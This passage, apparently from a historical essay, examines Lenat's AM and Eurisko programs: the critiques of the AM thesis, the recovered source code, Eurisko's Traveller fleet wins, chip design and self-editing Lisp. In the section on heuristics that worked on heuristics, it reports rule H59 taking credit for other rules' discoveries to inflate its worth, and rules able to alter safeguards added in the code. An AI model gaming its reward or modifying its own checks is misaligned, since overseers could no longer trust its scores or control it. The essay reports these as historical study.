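Subtracting gives 2t = 92, so t = 46 and s = 104. The 46 triple lumps would hold 138 rules, or 57% of the appendix. If each lump combined two rules instead of three, the share would be 76%.

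Miller thought that Lenat had contradicted himself here. Lenat seemed to concede that some "rules" in the thesis were a commentary on interleaved code, and then insisted that the control mechanism was precisely as described, with no hidden subtleties. Both statements can be true if, as Lenat's 1982 draft suggests, the complications were in some of the rules and the control code really was simple.

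Combining several heuristics in one block of code weakens the claim that AM worked through its heuristics. A rule with its own condition and action competes with every other relevant rule. When three rules share a block, the block can try one, pass the result to another, and skip the last if it isn't needed. The programmer has then decided the order of the steps, and this decision doesn't appear in any of the three English rules. A large block like this is closer to an ordinary subroutine for finding examples than to three rules of thumb.

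It also limits an experiment that people have wanted to run ever since, which is to delete a heuristic and see what AM no longer finds. To delete a rule inside a lump, the experimenter would first have to rewrite the lump, and the rewriting itself could cause a bad result. Lenat himself credited AM, along with work of the same period such as the medical program MYCIN, with showing why rules should stay separate in the code as well as on paper.

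### Rules that leave the important word undefined

Lenat conceded that he hadn't described the rules in enough detail. He was responding to the audit's discussion of several rules, including a comment attached to rule 144. He said the comment described the effect of one of AM's rules, which was to keep attention on a subject. AM's code carried out the other cited rules as specific changes to values in the slots of concepts. "It is the RULES that have not been adequately detailed, not the control mechanism," he wrote. He meant this as a defense, but AM's control loop was so simple that the rules made up nearly all of the program.

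The heuristic that led AM to primes is a good test of how far the English goes. Miller reprints it from the thesis. In shortened form:

```
If   the task is to fill in examples of F,
     F is an operation from A to B,
     AM knows more than 100 examples of A,
     applying F to them gave more than 10 items in B,
     at least one of these is a distinguished member
     (especially an extremum) of B
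Then for each distinguished member b, create the concept
     of those x in A for which F(x) is b
```

Much of this is exact, and the full rule even includes a formula for the new concept's worth and allots half of the task's remaining processor time to the concepts it creates. But it doesn't define "distinguished". When F is Divisors, an extreme result is a set with as few members as possible, so a set of two divisors isn't extreme. AM must have treated two-item sets as distinguished for some other reason, apparently because it already had a concept for them.

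A programmer who rebuilt AM from this rule would have to choose what one adjective in it means. If it covers only extremes, the program gets a class whose sole member is 1 and doesn't reach the primes by this route. If it covers every kind of set that has its own starting concept, the program gets the primes, along with the numbers that have three divisors. Both programs would follow the printed rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain the discovery. Much of the explanation is in whatever Lisp code implemented the adjective.

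### A discovery with no rule behind it

Miller also looked for rules that ought to be in the appendix and found that one seemed to be missing. In task 29 of the reported run, AM was checking examples of set union. It found that the union of two sets was often equal to one of them, and from this it defined the concept of a superset. The mathematics is simple:

x ∪ y = y exactly when every member of x is also in y.

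A pair of sets passes the test "the union equals the second set" exactly when the second set contains the first. Miller calls the resulting concept crucial to AM's later development, but he could find no listed heuristic that would have made AM compare a union with the sets that went into it.

The missing rule is easy to write. When checking examples of an operation, AM would compare each result with each input and, if they were often equal, define the class of inputs for which this happens. The rule applies well beyond sets. With multiplication, it picks out pairs in which one number is 1 or 0. A rule this general would have been one of AM's better heuristics, so its absence from the list is odd.

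It seems most likely that Lenat coded it inside one of the lumps and forgot it when he wrote out the English versions. Miller blamed the mismatches in general on Lenat's "rather over-fanciful translations from LISP code to plain English", and did not suspect anything worse. But a reader who wants to know which heuristics AM needed can't use a list that is missing one of them, particularly if nobody knows how many others are missing.

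Lenat reported that AM never found numbers if he removed equality from its starting concepts. But Miller noticed that many of the heuristics test whether two things are the same without using that concept. AM therefore had equality both as a concept it could study and edit, and as a basic ability that its rules could use. Lenat's experiment removed only the concept, so it shows that AM needed a definition of equality to mutate, but not how much AM depended on being able to compare things.

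### The "hacks", and what Lenat said about them

The most important exchange concerned code that Lenat had called a "hack". The audit listed several obscure passages of this kind. It was natural to suspect that special-purpose code, which the thesis mentioned but did not explain, had helped AM reach particular results.

Lenat denied this. He said that by "hack" he had meant knowledge of how to write code in Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp he used, and nothing specific to mathematics or to AM's behavior, and he regretted the word. But he went much further than he needed to and wrote that the obscurities were "at the heart of why and how AM worked". Lenat had started AM as a thesis on automatic programming, with Cordell Green as his adviser. He wrote that a fundamental source of its power was "the synthesis and empirical testing of tiny Lisp programs".

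The thesis attributes AM's results to its heuristics for mathematics and treats the writing of code as an implementation detail. The reply changes this account considerably by describing the writing of code as a main source of AM's power, and Lenat agrees that the thesis had left this obscure.

Miller had come across the same material and disliked it. Many heuristics seemed to him far too detailed, with instructions for taking apart logical formulas, recursive functions and lists. He complained that Lenat had given these low-level routines the same status as much more abstract rules of inference, and he wanted to separate them. This would make a tidier program, but AM's arithmetic started with the step from equality to "same size", which came from one of these low-level rules.

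Most small edits to most code produce nothing of interest, so if AM's power came from making and testing tiny programs, someone has to explain why so many of them were worth having. The Lisp-fit explanation answers this, and Lenat had it in print by 1983. His paper with Brown appeared in 1984, in the same issue of the journal as the audit. When two outsiders, Ritchie and Hanna, pressed him on how AM worked, he pointed to the code, though Eurisko's trouble with heuristics was also leading him to that explanation.

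Lenat's reply is weak evidence for the explanation, though. It doesn't count how many discoveries depended on edited code, and it refers readers to papers from 1975, the year before he finished AM. Those papers could explain the method but could hardly report how much it contributed to AM's results. Lenat also had a reason to say this, because it made the most suspicious part of the program its most interesting.

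The concession also doesn't distinguish the Lisp-fit explanation from its nearest rival, the operator-density explanation, on which AM's concept-creating operators produce many interesting concepts regardless of the internal code or guidance. Miller counted slightly more than 30 heuristics that explicitly construct concepts, and AM could also create concepts by running starting concepts such as Compose. The value of "tiny Lisp programs" could come from these operators or from Lisp. To find out which, someone would have to change one and keep the other the same.

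### Did Lenat tune AM to find arithmetic?

According to Miller, Ritchie and Hanna suggested in the 1981 version of their critique that Lenat had designed AM's concepts and heuristics to produce the behavior he reported. If he had adjusted AM after each run until it found primes, its discoveries would show little about discovery in general.

Lenat strongly rejected this. He wrote that he had designed almost all the concepts and their heuristics before coding AM and had changed virtually none of them afterwards. AM had also missed some discoveries he expected and made others he did not. Miller accepted this and concluded that the rules and concepts were not specially chosen.

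That conclusion is a bit too generous. Lenat's answer deals with tuning after the fact, but he could also have aimed at arithmetic from the start. He knew where elementary mathematics leads, and he included bags among the starting concepts. He likened AM's starting knowledge to a four-year-old's, and Miller himself objects to this. A small child can recognize a collection of things, but AM had explicit, separate definitions of bags, sets, ordered sets and lists, and even general categories such as structures without repeated elements.

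A good check would be to give AM a subject Lenat hadn't had in mind. He did try geometry, but the starting material was so similar in structure to the original that Miller thought one could learn very little from the result. AM produced some elementary concepts such as congruence, but it seemed to spend much of its time restating its number theory in terms of angles with whole-number sizes.

During the runs, the user supplied a few faster algorithms and named the concepts, and Miller explains how the names can mislead. AM's bags of T's were one *model* of the numbers, a set of concrete objects that behave like them. Lists of empty lists would have been another. The bags also have properties unrelated to number, such as being contained in many larger bags. A mathematician arrives at numbers by working out what such models share, but AM could not do this. It always needed concrete objects to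 manipulate, which Miller considered one of the major limits on what it could achieve.

Names can also make a result look bigger than it was. Miller passes on an observation by Alan Bundy, who discussed AM in a 1982 book on computer models of mathematical reasoning. Going by the examples in the thesis, what Lenat called Goldbach's conjecture was really something much easier, that every even number is the sum of *some number* of primes. This is trivial, because 2 is prime and every even number is a sum of 2s:

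4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 2 + 2 + 2, 8 = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2.

Goldbach's conjecture is hard because it allows only two primes. Miller thought AM could very easily have reached the real conjecture in the same way, and may well have done so on other runs. The published accounts do come from different runs, but a reader who sees only the name "Goldbach" would not know there was anything to check.

### What the audit does to the explanations

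Ritchie and Hanna used AM to illustrate a more general complaint, that much AI research consists of building large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content may not be clear. Other researchers can't build on such programs. The AM thesis reported what the program had found, but the rules it listed did not quite match the code, which made the results hard to reproduce.

Bobrow (1981) was blunter in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, a message to Lenat about a different manuscript. He wrote that the manuscript "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results". (ARPA was the US defense agency that funded the work.) Lenat said in his 1982 draft that he would not address the general complaint because he agreed with it.

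In a conference paper, *Learning from am*, Ritchie (1991) later observed that very little work apart from Lenat's own had built on AM's apparent breakthrough, which he thought had been hard to replicate or extend. The published chapter, *Learning from AM* (Ritchie, 1994), came out 18 years after Lenat's thesis. Poor documentation is surely part of the reason AM had so few successors, but other researchers may also have stayed away because AM had stalled and nobody knew how to prevent that.

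Lenat's thesis does not establish what caused AM's discoveries. Its list of heuristics is incomplete, its rules leave important words undefined, and it plays down the part of the program that Lenat later considered fundamental. Anyone who cites the thesis to argue that AM succeeded because of its heuristics is therefore relying on an account that Lenat himself revised.

The thesis also does not settle why AM stalled. Lenat blamed AM's lack of heuristics specialized for its new concepts. Miller doubted this and thought one could argue the reverse, that AM lacked powerful *general* rules for directing its attention. Almost half of the heuristics belonged to Any-Concept, near the top of the hierarchy, so a new concept could immediately draw on more than a hundred rules. Only about a quarter of the heuristics mainly directed attention. Miller suggested that AM would have done much better with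 goals to work towards, as mathematicians have when they come up with new concepts while trying to prove a theorem.

Lenat's experiments with the agenda give Miller's view some support. When AM chose at random among its top twenty tasks, it made interesting discoveries about a third as fast. Miller reports that when it chose at random from the whole agenda, its search kept expanding but made no progress. AM therefore needed some guidance, though rough guidance was enough to keep it productive. The experiments don't show whether better guidance would have kept it going for longer.

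None of this means that AM failed to make its discoveries. Ritchie and Hanna call its performance impressive and complain only that the techniques behind it are obscure. Lenat also told readers of his thesis which directory held the running program and invited them to "steal AM", which would have been reckless if the program were a fake. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011), which uses a later mathematical discovery program called HR, similarly credits Lenat, despite the criticism of his methods, with showing that heuristics for discovery can be formalized. That seems right about the program itself, but the formal version was the Lisp code, and most people had only the English descriptions.

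### The code comes back

For decades the code seemed to be lost, and Lenat told people who asked that he had kept no copy of either program. Then, in November 2023, a programmer who goes by White_Flame noticed that the thesis gave the names of AM's files, which were distinctive enough to search for, unlike "AM" itself. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the file names led to both programs in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Previous searches had failed because passwords protected Lenat's files until his death earlier that year.

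Another programmer, seveno4, then got Eurisko to run in Medley, a restored version of Interlisp. White_Flame reports that this took "almost no changes". The instructions seveno4 published are to compile the file, load it, and call the function Eurisko with a number from 0 to 100 that sets how much it prints. They include no record of what the program discovers.

Running old AI programs has lately become a research method. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes the revival of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. The paper argues that early AI programs "cannot be completely understood just from their descriptions". Ritchie and Hanna had already reached much the same conclusion about AM, working only from descriptions of it.

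AM's files could settle several of the old disputes, some of which require only reading the code. A reader could count the lumps and see which printed rules share one. The code should also show whether AM ran its rules twice, what made a set "distinguished", which piece of Lisp compared unions with their inputs, and whether the "hacks" really contain nothing specific to mathematics. A reader could also check whether Canonize, the operation that turned "same size" into numbers, would work on tests unrelated to size.

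However, the files differ from the program described in the thesis. According to the thesis, a loader called LT brings in three other files, TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6. White-flame notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that someone later split TOP6 into two files, and that the available CON6 is much newer than the rest. The archive still has older versions of CON6, which might be the right ones. The name probably stands for "concepts", and if so, this is the file whose version matters most. If it contains a fast algorithm for divisors, for example, Lenat could have put it there before the first run or saved it after a user typed it in.

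The older versions may also help test Lenat's claim that he changed virtually none of the concepts and heuristics after coding AM. If dated copies of the same file differed only by repairs and tidying, that would support his claim. If rules about divisors appeared shortly before the run that found primes, the suspicion of tuning would be much stronger. The comparison can go back only as far as the oldest surviving copy, and it can't show what Lenat was aiming for when he first chose the concepts.

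The code doesn't record what people did during a session. Finding out how much the user steered AM, or which of several runs produced the real Goldbach conjecture, would require complete session records, including everything the user typed. white-flame invites people to add any demonstration logs that turn up in the archive. Without such records for the reported runs, Lenat's prose accounts remain the main evidence.

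A working copy of AM would also allow experiments that Lenat considered impractical, such as removing heuristics one group at a time. But it would not automatically repeat the original runs, because AM chose many of its examples at random and limited its work by time. On a computer 10,000 times faster, the 41 seconds that AM allowed for checking examples of primes would be enough to do nearly five days of the old machine's work. The experimenter would have to scale the time limits down, and even then some operations would have sped up more than others. If the scaled program still found numbers and primes, that would be good evidence that the discoveries were robust. If it didn't, the cause could be the time limits, the mixed files or the newer Interlisp, and finding out which would take a lot of work.

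## Eurisko's runs as a test of the representation account

By 1982 Lenat believed that he had restored, in Eurisko, the match between operators and code that AM had lost. If he was right about AM, Eurisko should have kept up a good hit rate in subjects that Lisp doesn't happen to suit, and it should have written useful heuristics. He had run it in eight subjects by then. Two of these were heuristics and slots themselves, which Eurisko worked on alongside everything else. Lenat gives these details for the other six:

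| Subject | What people supplied | Machine time | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AM's starting ideas about sets, 50 heuristics, some faster algorithms | about 500 hours | 1,000 concepts considered, 200 judged interesting, including 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot |
| Fleet design | 146 records, a starting fleet, daily editing of the heuristics | 1,300 hours | fleets that won two tournaments |
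| Chip design | a design language, an expert's advice | roughly 10,000 hours | about one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates |
| Lisp programming | records for 200 Lisp functions and half of Eurisko's own | not reported | a bug in Interlisp, a few heuristics |
| Simulated evolution | a simulation of competing animals | not reported | heuristics for mutations that belong together |
| Other games | general concepts and strategies | not reported | weak play at Go |

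(The chip figure is his remark that this work took ten times as long as the fleets, which had taken over a thousand hours.)

### Mathematics again

Mathematics allows the most direct comparison with AM, since Eurisko repeated many of the same discoveries. Eurisko spent about half its time defining useful objects and operations, a quarter defining awful ones, and a quarter trying to make new heuristics and slots. Lenat calls this a bit better than AM's hit rate. About two thirds of the time Eurisko spent on concepts was therefore productive, but only 200 of its 1,000 concepts (20%) were interesting, whereas Lenat had found 65% of AM's new concepts acceptable. Perhaps Eurisko dropped most of its bad ideas quickly, and AM's count left such ideas out. Without a common measure, nobody can tell whether the new representation raised the hit rate in mathematics, the only subject where AM had set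 a baseline.

One of the new heuristics was that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast algorithm to compute it. Eurisko got this from multiplication, which was quick, while its inverse, factoring, was very slow. But Eurisko did not find the faster algorithm itself. Lenat replaced its slow factoring method by hand, much as AM's user had done.

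Lenat was disappointed that Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers. He suggested that so many great minds had worked on elementary mathematics that little remained to find. But that doesn't explain why Eurisko failed to rediscover the rules of thumb that number theorists already use, when AM had rediscovered primes. He also suggested that he had organized the mathematical knowledge in a rigid, traditional way. This is hard to reconcile with the Lisp-fit explanation, which treats elementary mathematics as the subject that the representation suited best. Perhaps a representation can suit concepts and still be bad for finding heuristics about them, but then "fit" has two different meanings.

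### The fleet game

Eurisko's best-known result comes from Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships and then fought each other. The battles left little room for tactics, so fleet design mostly decided the winner. Each ship had about 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible designs per ship, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

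Lenat wrote 146 records for the game by hand, each about half a page long. They covered weapons, kinds of damage, and how to simulate a battle. The record for energy guns is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament. He also supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships, along with operators for changing it.

Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets. After each battle, it listed the differences between the winner and the loser and generated several rules that would have predicted the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit them, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between those fleets.

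The first changes to the fleets were random, but fleets with more ships, smaller ships or thicker armor soon proved better. Once Eurisko's ships had enough armor to be immune to energy guns, fleets with energy guns kept losing, and the worth of that weapon fell from 500 to 100. One general rule from these runs was to choose a nearly, but not quite, extreme solution. The final fleet accordingly had 96 ships out of a possible 100.

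Some discoveries were accidents. In one simulated battle, a tiny, agile lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko made this a design rule, and later found a strange ship that was useful only for destroying such lifeboats.

The fleet is described outside Lenat's papers. *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues, 1995), a discussion among Traveller players, lists 75 slow, armored missile ships, 11 larger ships and ten small ones, and says that a Traveller magazine printed the design without mentioning a computer. The listed prices add up to 1.23 trillion credits, which is over budget, but a 20% discount on every ship after the first of its class would bring them to 0.998 trillion, so the list is probably genuine. One player thought the fleet's many weak weapons served as armor, because the rules let a defender choose which weapon a hit destroyed. Lenat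 gives the same reason for the single laser on most of the ships.

In Lenat's typical battle, the enemy's 20 large ships sank 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost 5. Each enemy ship was therefore about 14 times as deadly as one of Eurisko's. Pete, in *CT Only*, a later forum thread, explains the win by Lanchester's law. In its usual form, this says that a fleet's strength is the effectiveness of each ship times the square of the number of ships, because extra ships both add fire and take longer to destroy:

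enemy: (15/20) × 20² = 300

Eurisko: (5/96) × 96² = 480

So the swarm should win, and in this battle it did, with about 46 ships left.

It's less clear that anyone needed Eurisko to think of this. The game's designers had used a mathematical model that favored about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. But Lenat says the runner-up's fleet also had heavy armor, few large weapons and low agility, so at least one person had reached the main idea without the program. That player's fleet lacked the lifeboat. Lenat explained that if Eurisko's side were losing, it could put only the lifeboat in the front line, repair everything else and start again. His opponent then surrendered.

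Housman (1982) gives a separate account in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, though he never mentions Eurisko. He wrote that the "rocks", ships made from hollowed-out asteroids like most of Lenat's fleet, had won the 1981 tournaments and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. He wanted to ban repairs during battle, make every ship possible to hit, and stop designers from buying single weapons just to absorb damage, which he described as current practice. Other players had probably found some of the same loopholes.

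Lenat's claim that the win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States is doubtful. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) lists three tournaments in 1981, each with a different winner, and says there was no national play-off. The hobby blog gives no source, and it calls the other two winning fleets conventional, which doesn't fit well with Housman's remark about rocks. But Housman, too, refers to several tournaments.

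### How much of the fleet was Lenat's

Lenat inspected the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, or about a hundred times over 1,300 hours. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He split the credit for winning "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and insisted that neither could have won alone. He said the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them.

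A player who replied to Pete thought, from reading Lenat's magazine article, that Lenat himself came up with at least one important idea, the use of drop tanks. These external fuel tanks let the fleet meet the tournament's travel requirement without giving up space inside the ships.

Later retellings leave out Lenat's part in the runs. The forum page *Rules and Game Conventions* reprints part of a 2009 *New Yorker* article for which Lenat was interviewed. According to the article, he gave Eurisko no advice, and its ships had no defenses. But according to his 1983 report, he edited its rules every morning, and the 1981 ships were mostly armor. The article also describes a hundred computers running ten hours a night for about a month, or some 30,000 hours in total. The earlier figure of 1,300 hours is more believable. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style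 profile based on an interview, reports about 10,000 simulated battles. Over 1,300 hours, that averages about 8 minutes per battle, well within Lenat's range of 2 to 30.

The second tournament would be the better test of whether Eurisko had learned anything general, because the organizers had changed the rules. Lenat says that many of its general heuristics still applied, and that the "nearly extreme" rule quickly led to a ship with almost no defense, the opposite of the year before. He told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the event. However, Housman's draft was among Lenat's files by February 1982, with comments from someone who had discussed the changes with Housman, so Lenat may have known months in advance what was likely to change. Neither Pete nor Hobby Pages could find the 1982 fleet, so the evidence for the second win and for the role of the old heuristics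 is mainly Lenat's own account.

Lenat says that Eurisko used no new technique to derive its design rules, and that its apparent power came from a representation suited to rules about ships. But the game came with a simulator that showed clearly how well each fleet performed. A much simpler program could have changed one thing at a time and kept whatever won. Since more ships, smaller ships and more armor each helped, it might have reached much the same fleet without any heuristics. Lenat argued that the space was too large for systematic or random search, but step-by-step improvement is neither. The LessWrong post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposes repeating the win without Eurisko. Lenat reports no such comparison from the time.

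### Chips, and who changed the language

In chip design, Eurisko assembled a device, worked out its behavior, and checked whether it did anything useful. It started at the level of charged particles moving through treated silicon, and soon rediscovered standard components. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor who served as the expert, decided this level was too low. He and Lenat switched to a language of conduction paths, agreeing that Gibbons would work out how to build any interesting design Eurisko found.

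A systematic search at the new level turned up, by luck, a compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Lenat then brought the heuristics back, and rules about symmetry almost immediately produced a small device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at once. This device became the basic building block of the later designs. Johnson also mentions a less practical result, a new memory cell that, according to Lenat, "can be realized most efficiently on the surface of a Mobius strip".

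Only about one in 500 of Eurisko's plausible candidates was interesting, yet Lenat names chip design and the fleet game as the two subjects where it found valuable concepts as well as useful heuristics. He considered this rate about right, because the search would have been hopeless in the 1980s at one in a billion and nobody would have needed a program at one in five. Eurisko's candidates may not correspond exactly to AM's new concepts, but the gap between the two programs' hit rates is large enough to matter. A program with a low hit rate can still do well if it can test ideas quickly, so the rate alone doesn't show how well a representation suits a subject.

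The most important change of representation here came from Gibbons, though Eurisko made smaller ones. In its records of chip devices, the slot for parts had grown to dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic proposed dividing any slot with at least three times the average number of entries, and another suggested ways to divide it, such as by the form of the entries. Eurisko replaced the slot with separate ones for gates, doped regions and so on. Lenat thought AM had needed this kind of repair, and Eurisko did it on its own. But such repairs were rare, and sorting a long list by the form of its entries is much easier than seeing that a whole language describes devices at the wrong level.

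### Editing Lisp, including its own

The Lisp runs bear most directly on the Lisp-fit explanation. The best-known episode concerns two functions that compare their inputs. EQ returns true if the inputs are the same object in memory, while EQUAL returns true if they have the same contents. Two separately built copies of the list (A B) are EQUAL but not EQ. Eurisko had a record for each function but no link between the records. After collecting examples, it correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL.

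A heuristic then suggested adding an EQ test at the front of EQUAL, to save time when the inputs were identical. To Lenat's surprise, this worked. It should have made no difference, but a small bug in his version of Interlisp made EQUAL slow in this case. The bug was fixed soon after he learned of it.

Next, Eurisko went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Lenat says that most changes from EQUAL to EQ caused bugs and most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless, since he had chosen between the two functions with some care. A few changes were improvements. Eurisko also specialized a general rule about using faster functions into "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time". The condition "if you can" is important because, as the bugs had shown, EQ cannot always replace EQUAL.

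Eurisko then worked out which objects can be EQUAL without being EQ, and put the remaining objects, Lisp's atoms, in a class of their own. This led it to overwrite the CDR of atoms, which wrecked the Lisp system it was running in. It later defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, based on EQ and a list-joining function that alters the lists it joins. Lenat thought this concept was useful for any Interlisp programmer.

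These experiments succeeded only on functions that people had already divided among the slots of a record. Edits to ordinary, undivided code almost never worked. This is the best evidence from Eurisko's runs for the Lisp-fit explanation, because the program, operators and subject were the same while the form of the code differed. However, Lenat gives no counts, and he had made records for only about half of Eurisko's own functions. If he started with the simpler ones, edits to them might have worked better whatever form the code took.

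Eurisko's control code suggests that dividing code among slots wasn't enough to make edits safe, though it may have been necessary. Lenat stored the main loop as records too, so that the program could improve it. The loop chose a topic, then a task within the topic, then a rule for the task. He wrote that changes to this code "always resulted in bugs". Part of the trouble may be that a mistake in the main loop affects everything the program does, while a bad definition spoils only one concept. Lenat blamed Eurisko's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

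Having the control code in records did help, but more modestly. Each heuristic had a quick first check and a slower full check, and the program recorded how long each took. Many times, Eurisko detected that a new heuristic's "quick" check was slower than its full one and corrected the problem.

### Heuristics that worked on heuristics

In one experiment on its own rules, Eurisko tried to generalize a heuristic called H12 because the heuristic had often been successful. The quick check in H12 joined several tests with AND. Another heuristic replaced AND with OR, so passing any one test was enough.

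The new version passed its quick check much more often, but the full check then rejected all the extra cases. The edit had gained nothing, and Eurisko deleted the new rule. It also wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in a condition of a heuristic;
- never generalize the quick check of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in a slot.

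Each of these generalizes from a single failure, probably too far. Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second. This is a clear case of a program learning a heuristic about making heuristics, which Lenat had wanted since 1976, though the lesson was only about what to avoid. The episode also shows an operator failing on a short piece of code in a specialized slot, where it should have worked best.

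Another heuristic, H59, soon had a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but he eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded rules for valuable discoveries, so H59 collected rewards for other rules' work. Lenat had trouble preventing this kind of thing because the rules could change any safeguard he added to the code. He finally put a small part of the program where the rules could not modify it.

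Eurisko also produced a heuristic for deleting all heuristics written by the machine. This heuristic was one of the first chosen for deletion, which solved the problem. Johnson adds that some new heuristics did little except trigger themselves again, which put the program in an endless loop.

These failures had little to do with the length or form of the code. H59 was presumably short, it ran correctly, and it made a meaningful change to a slot. The fault was in how Eurisko measured a rule's worth, and a better match between operators and representation might only have produced rules like H59 faster. Lenat's morning inspections partly made up for this, since he could recognize a worthless rule even when its score was 999.

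### What the runs can separate

It is hard to tell why Eurisko succeeded by comparing its results across subjects. The fleet game had a fast simulator, many hand-written records and an inventor who inspected the rules daily. Mathematics had AM's old concepts and less than half the machine time. Chip design had an expert and far more machine time. If Eurisko did better at the fleet game than at mathematics, any of these differences could be the reason.

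Lenat's inspections also make the hit rate hard to interpret. The rules he removed could do no further damage, and those he rewarded had more influence on what came next. A high share of good heuristics at the end could reflect his taste as much as Eurisko's operators.

Comparisons within a subject are more useful. In simulated evolution, animals competed, and the fittest produced mutated offspring. Eurisko recorded which changes tended to occur together in improved animals and used this to guide later mutations. For instance, an animal that became worse at defending itself was more likely to become better at sensing predators. One guided mutation produced thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat says the animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly when heuristics guided it. The representation seems to have been the same in both cases,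 so the heuristics made the difference.

The chip runs also suggest that heuristics matter. After the switch to conduction paths, systematic search found something by luck, and then the symmetry rules found something better almost at once. The Lisp runs instead support the representation account, because edits succeeded on code divided into parts and failed on undivided code. Lenat gave no numbers for these comparisons and didn't plan any of them as a controlled experiment. Still, together they fit his view by 1983 that a program needs a suitable representation first and then good heuristics, rather than the stronger claim that a suitable representation makes guidance nearly unnecessary.

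Heuristics may not have been enough for AM either. Johnson reports that its hit rate fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, figures that do not appear in Lenat's thesis. Lenat then added some new heuristics to test his diagnosis, but the hit rate rose only slightly. If Johnson's account is accurate, either Lenat chose the wrong heuristics or a lack of them was only part of the problem.

### Whether Eurisko stalled

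Nobody published figures like these for Eurisko. The closest thing to a record of it stalling comes from the fleet game Traveller, for which it had created a separate agenda. This agenda shrank as Eurisko ran out of things to try, and days later Eurisko merged it back into the agenda for games in general. That isn't very surprising, because the game had a fixed set of rules to exploit. The lack of powerful new heuristics in mathematics was a more serious sign, because the program was meant to create them.

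At the end of his 1983 paper, Lenat said he wanted to concentrate on chips and was looking forward to the next Traveller tournament. He withdrew after the organizers told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again. *EURISKO/AM review* (AllenRobert, 1984), a summary posted to an online AI discussion group in March 1984, treats Eurisko as an ongoing project and a notable success, though it relies entirely on Lenat's own papers. Johnson also wrote about Eurisko in the present tense that August.

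In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to give a computer a very large store of everyday knowledge, which people would enter by hand. White_Flame says that Lenat originally intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for Eurisko, and the Alignment Forum's page on Eurisko says that he started it to supply the program with general knowledge. Both accounts are brief and were written much later, but they agree. Lenat seems to have set Eurisko aside because he had come to believe that it would stall, or that it already had in the ways he cared about. The published record doesn't show Eurisko coming to a halt as AM did.

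### The knowledge explanation

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford colleague and pioneer of expert systems, wrote that Eurisko was ultimately limited by its lack of a large share of "consensus reality", the mass of facts that everyone knows and nobody bothers to state. They had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. Their new account, the knowledge explanation, is that both AM and Eurisko stalled because they lacked a large store of common knowledge.

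They argued that learning happens at the edge of what a learner already knows. A learner understands a new idea by connecting it to old ones, so a program with few old ideas soon runs out of connections to make. People who get stuck can fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant field. Eurisko could do this only within the few subjects Lenat had entered.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of how knowledge can make an edit succeed. An expert system has three rules for cleaning up spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid, and all three use lime. When the lime runs out, the program replaces it with lye, the most similar chemical. The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid but not for sulphuric acid. Lime neutralizes sulphuric acid and also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, while lye only neutralizes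 it. If each rule had included the reason for using lime, the program could have determined where the replacement was safe.

All three rules are short, and swapping one word in each is as simple as an edit can be. A more compact language wouldn't prevent the mistake, but one more fact about lye would. The same could be said of the EQ and EQUAL edits. To know whether a replacement is safe, Eurisko would have had to know why the programmer needed EQUAL there.

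Other results from 1983 also fit the representation account. Eurisko tried to model its users, for instance by guessing that someone who wrote j for the square root of −1 was an engineer. It learned very little about them, which didn't surprise Lenat, because the program had no deep model of how people use computers. He also blamed missing knowledge when the program broke its own control code.

Most of these cases, however, concern knowledge of a particular subject, such as chemistry, programming or the psychology of users, so they don't show that Eurisko needed common sense. A program with a thorough knowledge of Lisp might have edited its own code much better without knowing that people sleep at night. Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for broad knowledge relies on the usefulness of distant analogies, but in his 1983 papers Lenat doesn't describe a run that failed for lack of one.

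The fleet game even counts a little against them. Lenat had written that Eurisko could explore the rules with few preconceptions "thanks to its absence of common sense knowledge", while human players built the fleets that would make sense in a real war. The two views can be reconciled, since ignorance may help a program find loopholes in a closed game and still limit its progress elsewhere. But if common sense knowledge can also hinder a program, adding more of it won't always lead to more discoveries.

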